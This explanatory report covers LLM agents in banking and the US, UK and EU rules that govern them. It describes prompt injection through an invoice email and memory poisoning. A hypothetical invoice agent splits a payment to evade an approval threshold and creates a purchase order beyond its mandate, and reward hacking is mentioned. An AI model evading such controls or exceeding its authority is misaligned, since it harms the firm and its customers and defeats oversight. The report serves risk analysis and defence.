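# Safety and assurance of LLM agents in financial services

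## What a financial agent is and where its actions can go wrong

Banks, brokers, insurers and payment firms have begun to give work to software agents built on large language models. Such an agent may read an invoice and pay it, assemble the file on a disputed card charge, check a new customer's documents or place an order in a market. Safety concerns the harm these agents can do to customers, the firm and markets, and the measures that prevent or limit that harm. Assurance concerns whether the firm has good grounds, which an outsider can examine, for believing that those measures work for its chosen use.

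### From language model to agent

A large language model is a program that predicts which pieces of text are likely to follow a given text, and builds up an answer by repeating that prediction. Developers train it on very large quantities of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. It can then summarise, classify and answer questions, but it can also produce fluent false statements, known as hallucinations. On its own, a model only returns text, so returning the words "payment sent" does not move any money.

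An agent is a language model that is connected to tools and given a goal, and that chooses and carries out several steps itself. The software around the model supplies the goal and a list of tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as reading a mailbox, querying a ledger or submitting a payment. The model returns a request to call one of them with specific values. The software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next request. This loop continues until the task is complete or the software stops it. Some authorities use the word "agent" more broadly. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, uses it in the glossary of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for any system designed to perform complex, extended tasks autonomously,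 whether or not it generates language.

A financial agent is a system made up of a model, its instructions, tools, permissions, data and software checks, and the people around it. The same model can therefore be harmless in one bank and dangerous in another, depending on which tools it can call and who reviews the result. The parts of the system often come from different companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes between the firms that deploy agents, the providers of tools and "harnesses" (the software that runs the loop), and the third parties that agents deal with, such as merchants.

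A chatbot uses the same kind of model as an agent but only gives an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. Customers can't always tell which one they are using, because a chat window may be connected to an agent that can change their address or move money.

The fixed-rule automation that banks have used for decades also takes actions, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. A rule that pays every invoice whose amount equals the purchase order will stop at an invoice in a foreign currency, and it will do so the same way every time, which makes it easy to test. An agent may well work out what the foreign invoice means, but its steps are not written in advance and may differ from day to day for the same invoice. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written in January 2026 for FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, describes agents as able to plan, decide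 and act "without predefined rules or logic programming". It adds that they lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the predictability that traditional supervision relies on.

A credit-scoring model, unlike an agent, takes a fixed set of inputs, such as income and repayment history, and returns one number, which analysts can later compare with what borrowers did. Banks document, independently check and monitor such models under an established practice called model risk management. Checking an agent means checking a sequence of actions, and often no later event shows which sequence would have been best. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, makes a similar distinction. In a framework for its examiners, the OCC (2026) notes that its principles of model risk management apply to models that are neither generative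 nor agentic.

### Drafting, recommending and executing

Ruppert lists six types of agent that brokerage firms are beginning to explore: agents that converse with users, write software, detect fraud, monitor trades and money-laundering alerts, run business processes and execute trades. The FSB's list, which covers AI more generally, adds lending, insurance claims, payments and investment advice. These lists show where the software is used but not how much authority it has. An agent can draft material for a person to use, recommend a particular action for a person to accept or refuse, or execute an action without waiting for anyone. Agents can do most financial work in any of these three ways.

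| Work | Drafting | Recommending | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Summarises an invoice | Proposes to pay or hold it | Submits the payment |
| Card disputes | Gathers receipts and messages into a file | Proposes a refund | Credits the customer's account |
| Customer checks | Summarises identity documents | Proposes to accept or refuse the customer | Opens or blocks the account |
| Money-laundering alerts | Writes up the history of a suspicious transfer | Proposes to close or escalate the alert | Closes the alert |
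| Credit files | Extracts figures from a borrower's accounts | Proposes a decision and a limit | Grants or declines the loan |
| Trading | Summarises news about a share | Proposes an order | Places the order |
| Advice | Writes notes for the adviser | Proposes a portfolio to the adviser | Rebalances the customer's portfolio |

How accurate a system has to be depends heavily on what its output is used for. In one case the FSB collected, a medium-sized commercial bank uses a generative AI assistant to extract data from small businesses' documents and draft credit proposals. The assistant cut the time needed to prepare a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. It extracted financial data with "over 80%" accuracy, which may be good enough for a draft that a credit officer then checks, but would be far too low for a system that paid out money based on that data.

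Another bank in the same collection runs an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to develop or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, so it has considerable influence even though it cannot put a new rule into effect on its own. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with the same period of 2025. The FSB says the agent contributed to the fall but gives no comparison that would separate the agent's effect from that of other changes.

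The FSB reports little evidence that generative AI is being used fully autonomously in trading. Firms are exploring agents that scan news, generate signals and prepare execution instructions but do not execute the trades.

An action can belong in a different column than it first appears to. If an agent sends a customer a message with the wrong fee or interest rate, the firm has made a false statement, even though writing a message looks like drafting. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples place agent-initiated customer communications in the second highest of four risk tiers, alongside AI-assisted underwriting, and real-time credit decisions in the highest. When an employee approves an agent's recommendation without reading it, the agent is in effect executing the action.

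### One invoice through an invented bank

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. For each invoice, the agent takes seven steps: it opens the email, extracts the details, finds the purchase order, compares the two, decides whether to pay, submits the payment and records it. The agent handles 2,000 invoices a day, or 500,000 over a year of 250 working days. Ten per cent of them, 200 a day, exceed 10,000 dollars.

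The agent receives an invoice for 12,400 dollars from a company that services the bank's cash machines. It extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the currency and the bank account. It may read 12,400 as 124,000, or supply an order number that isn't on the invoice. When it compares the invoice with the purchase order, it may overlook that the bank has already paid half. If the payment tool returns no confirmation, it may submit the payment again and pay the supplier twice. These are all errors, meaning that the agent pursues the right goal under the right instructions but gets a fact or a calculation wrong.

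An attacker can also exploit the email. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Anyone who can email the bank can therefore add a sentence to an invoice, in white text on a white background if necessary, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account. If the agent obeys, the failure is manipulation by prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. An ordinary forged invoice misleads its reader about a debt, but an injected instruction can also replace the agent's task, for instance by telling it to forward the rest of the mailbox. The FSB also describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker inserts malicious data into the knowledge store an agent consults, so that the influence outlasts a single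 message.

Developers made progress against such attacks during 2025, and success rates fell, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). This is somewhat reassuring for a bank, but strangers can still email the agent. The law firm Steptoe, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), says prompt injection matters most for agents that hold sensitive information or have authority to execute transactions, and the invoice agent does both.

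An agent can commit misconduct, meaning that it breaks a rule to meet a target, even when the invoice is genuine and the agent reads it correctly. Suppose the bank requires a person to approve any payment above 10,000 dollars, but also tells the agent to clear every invoice on the day it arrives. If the approver has gone home, the agent might split a 12,400-dollar invoice into two payments of 6,200 dollars, which meets the target but evades the approval rule. Calling this misconduct describes what the agent did and makes no claim about its intentions. A related problem arises in training, where a system may find a loophole in the measure it is meant to maximise and raise its score without achieving the purpose behind it. The FSB calls this reward hacking.

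Overreach is a correct action outside an agent's mandate, which is the stated scope of what it may do, for whom, up to what amount and for how long. It is harder to notice because the result may be right. Suppose the department that booked the repair forgot to raise a purchase order. The agent finds the service contract and the engineer's report, correctly concludes that the bank owes the money, creates the missing purchase order and pays the right amount to the right account. But the bank had authorised the agent only to pay against purchase orders, not to write them, and keeping those two jobs separate is an old protection against fraud. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA lists among the risks of agents that they may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority".

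The FSB classifies these failures differently, separating unauthorised from erroneous actions and listing reward hacking among the causes of erroneous ones. Dividing them into error, manipulation, misconduct and overreach helps identify remedies. A model that reads invoices more accurately will make fewer errors, but it can still create a purchase order if the ledger tool permits that. One loss can also have more than one cause. An agent that changes a supplier's account details because of a planted instruction has been manipulated, and it has also overreached if the bank never authorised it to change them.

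### Why acting changes the risk

In the same framework, the OCC says that a "simple rules-based agent" that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The OCC's "agent" here need not contain a language model. Risk, in the OCC's view, may depend on the potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers and the degree of human oversight.

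If a model at the invented bank drafts a payment summary with an extra zero, a clerk may catch the error and correct it in a few minutes. If an agent submits the payment with that error, the bank may be unable to recall the money. A wire or an instant payment is generally final once the recipient's bank has credited it, and the sender must then rely on the recipient's goodwill or a court to get it back. The FSB warns that an agent's unauthorized actions may be difficult or impossible to override or remedy. Greenberg Traurig, in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), lists reversibility among the factors that examiners may consider, and expects closer attention to payment agents, real-time credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds.

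Volume matters as well, because an agent that handles 99.9% of invoices correctly still gets two wrong every day, or 500 a year. If instead each of the seven steps is 99.9% reliable and mistakes are independent, the chance that all seven go well is 0.999^7, or about 99.3%. That leaves roughly 14 faulty invoices a day, or 3,500 a year, if nobody catches the mistakes. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal. At the same reliability per step, about 18% of 200-step tasks would contain at least one mistake.

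However, these errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent that misreads a supplier's new invoice layout is likely to misread every invoice in that layout, whereas different clerks tend to make different mistakes. If an agent processes 2,000 invoices evenly over an eight-hour day, or 250 an hour, a fault that affects all of them and goes unnoticed for two hours would reach 500 payments. An article in the National Law Review highlights the OCC's point that a system may keep running normally, in the technical sense, while it takes harmful actions. For example, the log records a payment to the wrong account as completed, so it may not prompt anyone to investigate as a crash that stopped payments would.

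## Legal duties that stay with the firm when an agent does the work

The law of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union does not treat software as a legal person, so a bank can't name its agent as the party that broke a rule. A legal duty is an obligation in law or binding rules whose breach an authority can penalise. It falls on the firm and sometimes on particular people inside it. Existing law arguably already covers agents, because financial law attaches duties to activities, such as executing customers' orders or deciding who gets a loan, and a firm that uses software to carry on an activity is still carrying it on. The firm therefore answers for what the agent does, as it would if an employee had done it.

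In FINRA's view, US brokers keep their legal duties when an agent does the work. Ruppert's observations of January 2026 end with a notice that they neither create new requirements nor relieve firms of existing ones. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, told a New York conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He added that FINRA wants each firm to have people accountable for the processes that are moving to AI.

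### Testing the argument on hard cases

If a bank's chat agent tells a customer that an overdraft costs 5 dollars when it costs 35, the bank has made that statement, because the message went out through its own service. This is true even though no employee wrote or saw the message. Under US law on deceptive practices in consumer finance, a statement can be deceptive without intent if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters. Whether the bank must also honour the 5-dollar fee is a separate question of contract law. An agent can also bring a firm under duties it never planned for. If the customer asks the same agent whether to sell her shares and it recommends selling, the bank may have given investment advice, which requires a licence in many countries.

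An order counts as the firm's even if no employee intended it. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US broker, made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The trades cost the firm over 460 million dollars. The following year, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, fined Knight 12 million dollars because its checks on outgoing orders were inadequate. Knight's duty to have adequate checks applied even though nobody at the firm intended the trades.

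The argument is weaker where a law depends on someone's state of mind. US prohibitions on market manipulation generally require intent or recklessness. A trading agent might place and cancel orders in a pattern that misleads other traders even though nobody at the firm wanted that or had reason to expect it.

The invented bank could meet the same problem with its invoices. If its shares trade in the United States, securities law requires it to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that it makes payments only as management has authorised. The law also forbids anyone to knowingly circumvent those controls. A clerk who splits the 12,400-dollar invoice in two to avoid the approver breaks that rule, but if the agent splits it, probably no person has knowingly circumvented the controls. The SEC could still act against the bank for weak controls, but it would have to show that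 they were inadequate, which one bad payment doesn't prove.

Complying is also difficult in practice, even where the firm is clearly responsible for what the agent does, because many financial rules assume that a person did the work and can explain it afterwards.

### Supervising a broker's business

FINRA's main rule on supervision, *3110. Supervision*, requires a brokerage firm to supervise "each associated person" through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law, and final responsibility rests with the firm. Associated persons are, broadly, the people who work for the firm or control it. An LLM agent is not one of them, and the requirement to assign every registered person to a supervisor does not cover it either.

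But the rule also requires written procedures for supervising the types of business the firm does. Under these procedures, a registered principal (a manager whom FINRA has qualified to supervise) must review all transactions in the firm's securities business and record the review in writing. These requirements cover an order whether a person or a program placed it, so a firm can't avoid supervision by having no registered person do the work.

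A firm may find an agent harder to supervise than a junior broker. A principal can ask a broker why she placed a strange order and look at how she has handled similar ones, but with an agent the principal has just the order and a log of the steps before it. FINRA's *GenAI*, the chapter on generative AI in its latest oversight report, warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results difficult to trace or explain. Rule 3110 lets firms choose which transactions to examine closely on the basis of risk, so the principal does not have to study every order. But to choose well, the firm has to know which kinds of mistake the agent tends to make, and it may not know that until the agent has been running for some time.

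If a firm uses a second agent to check the first, FINRA Rule 3110 would still require a registered principal to carry out the review. FINRA also suggests that a firm relying on generative AI for supervision consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. Rule 3110 bars supervisors from supervising their own activities, but this applies to people, so it doesn't stop a firm from checking an agent with another copy of the same model, which may well overlook the same mistakes.

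Ruppert's observations come from conversations between FINRA staff and many member firms. He reports that agents are moving from discussion into early deployment, but he does not say how many firms use them or how often they go wrong. He repeats seven risks from the oversight report that FINRA (2025) published in December. They include overreach, poor traceability, badly designed rewards, action without human approval, disclosure of sensitive data and general-purpose agents' lack of industry knowledge.

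FINRA's oversight report suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to require human approval, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. These suggestions are not duties, but a broker that had followed none of them would struggle to argue that its system for supervising an agent was reasonably designed.

### Limits on orders and records of them

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, is much easier to apply to an agent because it governs orders rather than people. It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading venue, or that let customers do so. They must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier orders. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register,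 2010) also requires brokers to restrict their market access technology to authorised people and to send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

SEC staff guidance on the rule confirms that, with limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". For a trading agent, this almost certainly means that the check on an order's size has to run in software that the broker controls and the agent can't change. Instructing the model not to exceed the limit, or warning it when an order does, would not be enough, since the model might not act on either. In 2017, FINRA reported in *Market Access Controls* that some firms used "soft" blocks, which warned that an order breached a threshold but did not stop it. An agent could disregard such warnings much faster than a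 human trader.

An agent can also get around a limit on each order by sending several smaller ones, as the invoice agent did with its payment. Brokers therefore need limits on the total as well, and the rule's credit and capital thresholds apply in aggregate. A broker that buys the checks from a vendor is still responsible for them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that some firms relied on vendors' tools without understanding how the controls worked, and that some let a trading venue set their financial thresholds without the firm's involvement.

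After a bad order, the broker must be able to show what happened. SEC Rule 17a-3 requires it to record each customer order's terms and account, and when it received and entered the order. The record must also identify anyone who entered or accepted the order on the customer's behalf, or note that the customer entered it electronically. Neither description quite fits an order that the firm's own agent decided to place. Rule 17a-4 requires the broker to keep order records for three years, along with communications it sends and receives that relate to its business.

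Rule 17a-4 has no separate category for an agent's prompts, tool requests and intermediate text. A message to a customer clearly counts as a communication, but it is much less clear whether a model's working notes do, and firms may reach different answers. An order record shows what the agent did but not which news article or customer message prompted it, and running the agent again may produce a different result. It is therefore sensible for firms to store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used, as FINRA suggests, even where no rule clearly requires it.

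### Giving reasons for refusing credit

US credit law requires more of the firm, because the lender has to explain its decision to the applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons in writing or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low is not enough.

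The duty also covers business credit, with lighter requirements for companies whose revenue exceeded 1 million dollars in the previous year. The lender has this duty even if a third party sends the notice. However, the lender is not liable for the third party's mistake if the lender supplied accurate information on time and maintained reasonable procedures.

The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender with a conventional scoring model can compute them, for instance by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Regulation B treats any method that is not a statistically sound scoring system as judgmental, and for judgmental systems the reasons must relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". An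 agent that reads an applicant's bank statements and refuses the loan would therefore normally count as a judgmental system, even though the official interpretation for that category is written as if a person makes the decision.

The natural reading is that the lender must disclose the factors the agent relied on, but the lender may not know what they were. If asked, the agent will generate a plausible explanation after the fact, which may cite irregular income when working for a different employer would have changed the decision. The lender can test for this by rerunning the application with one detail changed at a time. In a non-binding circular, the CFPB told lenders using AI that they could not rely on the reasons listed in its sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate.

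A lender can avoid much of the difficulty by having the agent only extract figures from documents and leaving the decision to a conventional scoring model. When a lender combines methods, the CFPB requires the reasons for a denial to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. The reasons would then come from the scoring model, but they would still be wrong if the agent had misread the figures.

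The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) left this duty unchanged but amended the regulation's provisions on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. A neutral policy has a disparate impact when it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not authorise claims on that ground. If an agent refuses more women than men, a claim under the Act is now much harder unless someone can show that the agent treated them differently because of their sex. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them.

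The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the prohibition on discouraging applicants now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate, and no longer covers statements that merely create a negative impression. If a chat agent wrongly tells an applicant that the bank doesn't lend to people from her country, the statement expresses an intent to discriminate that nobody at the bank had. A court would have to decide whether the wording or the bank's actual intent matters.

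The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, but they may not last. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary* reports that housing and lending groups sued in May without asking the court to suspend the rule, and that written arguments run until January 2027. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced that a second group of plaintiffs sued in Massachusetts in October. The Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports that the amended regulation was still in effect in November. A lender that stops checking its agent for unequal results may have to resume if either court strikes the rule down.

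### Named managers and customer outcomes in the United Kingdom

British law can also hold senior managers personally responsible. Under the Senior Managers regime, which covers banks, insurers and most investment firms, regulators approve the people in the most senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaches a requirement, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the regulator to act against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business. The regulator must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

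The manager is therefore not automatically held responsible for every mistake an agent makes. Her responsibility depends on what she did about the risk, for example whether she knew which tools the agent could call and whether she acted on early warnings. Using an agent can also make it less obvious which manager is responsible. The invoice agent does work for the finance department, runs on systems that the technology department maintains and uses a model from an outside company. If the statements of responsibilities don't specify which manager oversees the agent, each may reasonably believe that somebody else does.

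The Consumer Duty, a set of rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has applied since July 2023 to products on sale. It requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers", which includes acting in good faith and avoiding foreseeable harm. Firms must also monitor the outcomes customers get and communicate in a way customers can understand. The duty falls on the firm. It does not cover the invoice agent's work, because the bank's suppliers are not its retail customers.

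The requirement to avoid foreseeable harm is demanding for a firm that uses a chat agent. It is widely known in the industry that language models invent facts, so the firm could hardly claim that an invented fee was unforeseeable. Testing is also harder than with printed material, which a firm can show to a sample of customers before sending it to everyone. An agent writes a new answer each time, so the firm has to test many conversations in advance and keep checking real ones, including those with customers who are confused, in debt or not fluent in English.

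### European rules that apply now, and those that come later

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment firms and others. It governs the risks of information and communication technology, so it covers the invoice agent if the invented bank is in the EU. The bank's management body is ultimately responsible for managing those risks. The bank also remains fully responsible for complying with financial law when it buys technology services from another company, whatever the terms of their contract.

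DORA requires firms to record, test and approve changes to their systems before putting them into use. This is difficult when a supplier updates the model behind an agent, because the agent's behaviour may change without any action by the firm. The firm would need to keep using a fixed version of the model or repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes it.

Firms must also report major incidents to their supervisor. DORA defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems and harms data or services. This definition probably does not cover an agent that misreads an invoice and pays the wrong account while every server runs normally. A separate category covers incidents in payment services, whether or not they involve technology, but it does not obviously extend to a bank paying its own suppliers.

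Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that a firm bases solely on automated processing, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation gives the refusal of an online loan application as an example. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can demand that a human intervene, present her case and contest the decision.

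If a bank's agent only recommends refusals, its recommendation may still count as an automated decision if staff nearly always follow it. The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning in 2023 to the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated scores for lenders, who then made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bank would need evidence that its staff have the authority and time to disagree with the agent, and that they sometimes do.

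The AI Act goes further but covers fewer uses. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect fraud, or if they assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. These categories don't cover company loans, car insurance or invoice payments. Firms that develop a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in automatic logging and design it so that people can oversee it. Firms that use one must monitor it, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. They must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it for these purposes. A bank that builds and uses its own agent to assess individuals' creditworthiness has both sets of duties.

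A bank can take on the developer's legal duties without meaning to. Under the EU AI Act, a firm that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the system's provider. If loan officers start asking a general office agent which applicants look creditworthy, and the bank adopts the practice, the bank may have become the agent's provider, with duties it assumed belonged to the software company.

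These high-risk duties under the AI Act will apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, deferred them. A European lender that uses an agent to refuse loans must already comply with DORA and data protection law, but before December 2027 it does not have to meet the AI Act's documentation and oversight requirements.

### Duties, triggers and evidence

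| Duty | What triggers it | Evidence the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision (FINRA Rule 3110) | A broker carries on securities business | Written procedures that cover the agent, and reviews recorded by a registered principal |
| Limits on orders (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | An order goes to a trading venue through the broker's access | Tests in which the controls stop forbidden orders, a list of who can change the limits, and the chief executive's annual certificate |
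| Records (SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4) | A broker handles an order or sends a business communication | Order records that show the agent's part, and stored messages |
| Reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B) | A lender refuses an application or takes other adverse action | The notice, and tests showing that the reasons given are the factors that decided the case |
| Senior Managers regime (UK) | The firm breaches a requirement in a manager's area | A statement of responsibilities that covers the agent, and a record of the steps the manager took |
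| Consumer Duty (UK) | The firm serves retail customers | Tests of the agent's answers, and data on outcomes for different groups of customers |
| Technology risk (DORA) | An EU financial firm relies on information technology | Management approval, records of tests and changes, and incident reports |
| Automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | A solely automated decision significantly affects a person | The legal ground for the decision, and cases in which staff reviewed and reversed one |
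| High-risk systems (AI Act, from 2 December 2027) | AI assesses an individual's creditworthiness, or risk and price in life or health insurance | Technical documentation, logs, a fundamental rights assessment, and the names of the people who oversee the system |

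## What financial supervisors expect of AI agents

Many legal duties leave the firm to decide how to meet them. For example, DORA requires a bank to test a new invoice-processing agent before using it, but does not specify how many invoices the agent must process correctly first. Supervisors fill part of this gap with supervisory expectations, which are guidance on what they will look for. This guidance is not binding, but a bank that departs from it may have to explain why to its supervisors.

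### How guidance without legal force changes what banks do

In the United States, bank examiners read a bank's records, question its managers and can write up a problem as a "matter requiring attention", which the bank is then expected to correct. An OCC rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, bars examiners from issuing such a finding merely because a bank has not followed guidance, though they may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice.

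Suppose an examiner finds that the invented bank has never written down what its invoice agent may do. She can tell the bank that its payment controls are weak if she can connect the weakness to a law or an unsafe practice, and she can use the guidance to illustrate better controls. She can't tell the bank that it has violated the guidance, but the bank would have to answer much the same question about its controls if she could.

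Examiners' power to insist on corrections may have narrowed. On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, issued a rule that defines an "unsafe or unsound practice" and revises how examiners issue matters requiring attention. The agencies want supervision to concentrate on material financial risks, according to Arnold & Porter's *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, and Enforcement Framework* (2026). The rule defines harm to a bank's financial condition as losses or other damage to its capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) notes that this definition covers every component of examiners' bank ratings except management.

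Poor supervision of an AI agent is a management problem long before it threatens a bank's finances. If the invoice agent has lost only a few thousand dollars, an examiner may struggle to show that the bank's financial condition is at risk. The examiner could still act if the agent had broken a law, although the OCC has also proposed standards that limit which legal violations can support a finding.

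Guidance also reaches banks through auditors and contracts. In February 2026, the US Treasury published a non-binding framework for managing AI risk in financial services. The law firm ZwillGen (2026) expects it to become a reference for examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations even where no regulator adopts it. Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have a reason to stress the importance of guidance, but a contract could make a suggestion binding. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) advises banks to write an agent's permitted actions into the agreement with its provider, which would bind the provider to limits that the OCC only suggested. A customer service agent might be allowed to answer questions about accounts and book appointments, but not to waive fees or issue refunds.

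### The model guidance that leaves agents out

For 15 years, the main US guidance on checking banks' models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. It set out how banks should manage model risk, from documenting a model's purpose, assumptions and data to having people independent of its developers test it. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017.

The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC announced in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the main activities of development, testing, validation, monitoring and governance. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, and they state that failure to comply with it "will not result in supervisory criticism".

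The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving".

Banks still have to govern the AI agents that the April guidance excludes. Steptoe notes that the agencies expect a bank's existing risk management and governance practices to determine suitable controls for the excluded AI. Banks' legal duties also still apply. But the guidance doesn't specify what controls agents need, so each bank has to work that out for itself.

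The 2011 guidance may not have covered an agent like the invented bank's, because it also defined a model by its quantitative estimates, and the invoice agent mainly produces payments. Many banks nevertheless put generative AI through their model risk procedures, because those were the most developed procedures they had. The exclusion therefore removed a familiar starting point more than a clear requirement.

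The April guidance can also apply to only part of a task. Suppose a lender's agent extracts income and debts from an applicant's documents and passes them to a conventional scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. If the lender validates the scoring model using figures that staff entered by hand, the results will be a poor guide to how it performs when the agent misreads a document. The lender therefore has to test the two together.

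In April, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" that would cover banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Agencies use such requests to collect evidence before deciding whether to write new guidance. No title on the OCC's list of bulletins up to 13 November 2026, almost seven months later, matches that description. The request would probably have appeared there if it had been issued, since the three agencies usually announce such joint work together. The list does include a September proposal for new guidance on managing third parties, with a longer comment period. The OCC's expectations of banks that buy their agents from suppliers may therefore change too.

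### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework for examining the AI that the April guidance excludes, in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in US government usage, and does not mean the systems are more intelligent than people. The framework applies to national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued a separate framework for state examiners in September.

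*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which the OCC says creates no new expectations. The framework's wording is also mild; Mayer Brown observes that the OCC describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. When the OCC published a programme for examining banks' cybersecurity in 2023, it likewise said that banks did not have to use it (ABA Banking Journal, 2023).

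The OCC has published a supervisory framework containing many of the questions its examiners may ask. Jones Day expects examiners to refer to it in upcoming examinations (*OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig suggests that banks keep an inventory of their AI uses and name an owner for each. The OCC doesn't require banks to use the framework, but a bank with payment agents would be unwise to ignore it.

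The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stronger as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. It divides the subject into 16 components under six pillars, and human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | Components | A question an examiner might ask about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which payments may the agent make, and from which accounts? |
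| Risk | Risk classification | What would the bank lose if the agent paid the wrong company? |
| Control | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | What stops a payment that the agent should not make? |
| Oversight | Governance, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting | Which manager is responsible for the agent, and what reports does she receive? |
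| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | How would the bank stop the agent and still pay its suppliers? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, third parties, internal audit | What evidence shows that the controls still work? |

The purpose component is the most concrete. The OCC suggests that a bank define an agent's limits in testable terms. For example, a tester can check the instruction "Pay only against an existing purchase order, and obtain approval above 10,000 dollars" by submitting an invoice with no purchase order and seeing whether the agent pays it. "Process supplier invoices efficiently" is too vague to test, because almost any payment could fit the description.

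Mayer Brown also quotes the OCC's view that activity outside the approved purpose may be a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". In the earlier case, the agent created a missing purchase order and then paid the right amount to the right supplier. The bank lost nothing, but under this view an examiner could still treat the payment as a failure, because the same permission would let the agent create a purchase order for a forged invoice.

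Model risk management is one of the 16 components. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some model risk management principles may be instructive for agents, but a bank may need to adapt them for systems that change often or give different outputs for the same input. The OCC excluded agents from its model guidance in April, then advised its examiners in November to draw on parts of the same discipline. The two positions are compatible because a bank can use independent checking without treating an agent as a formula.

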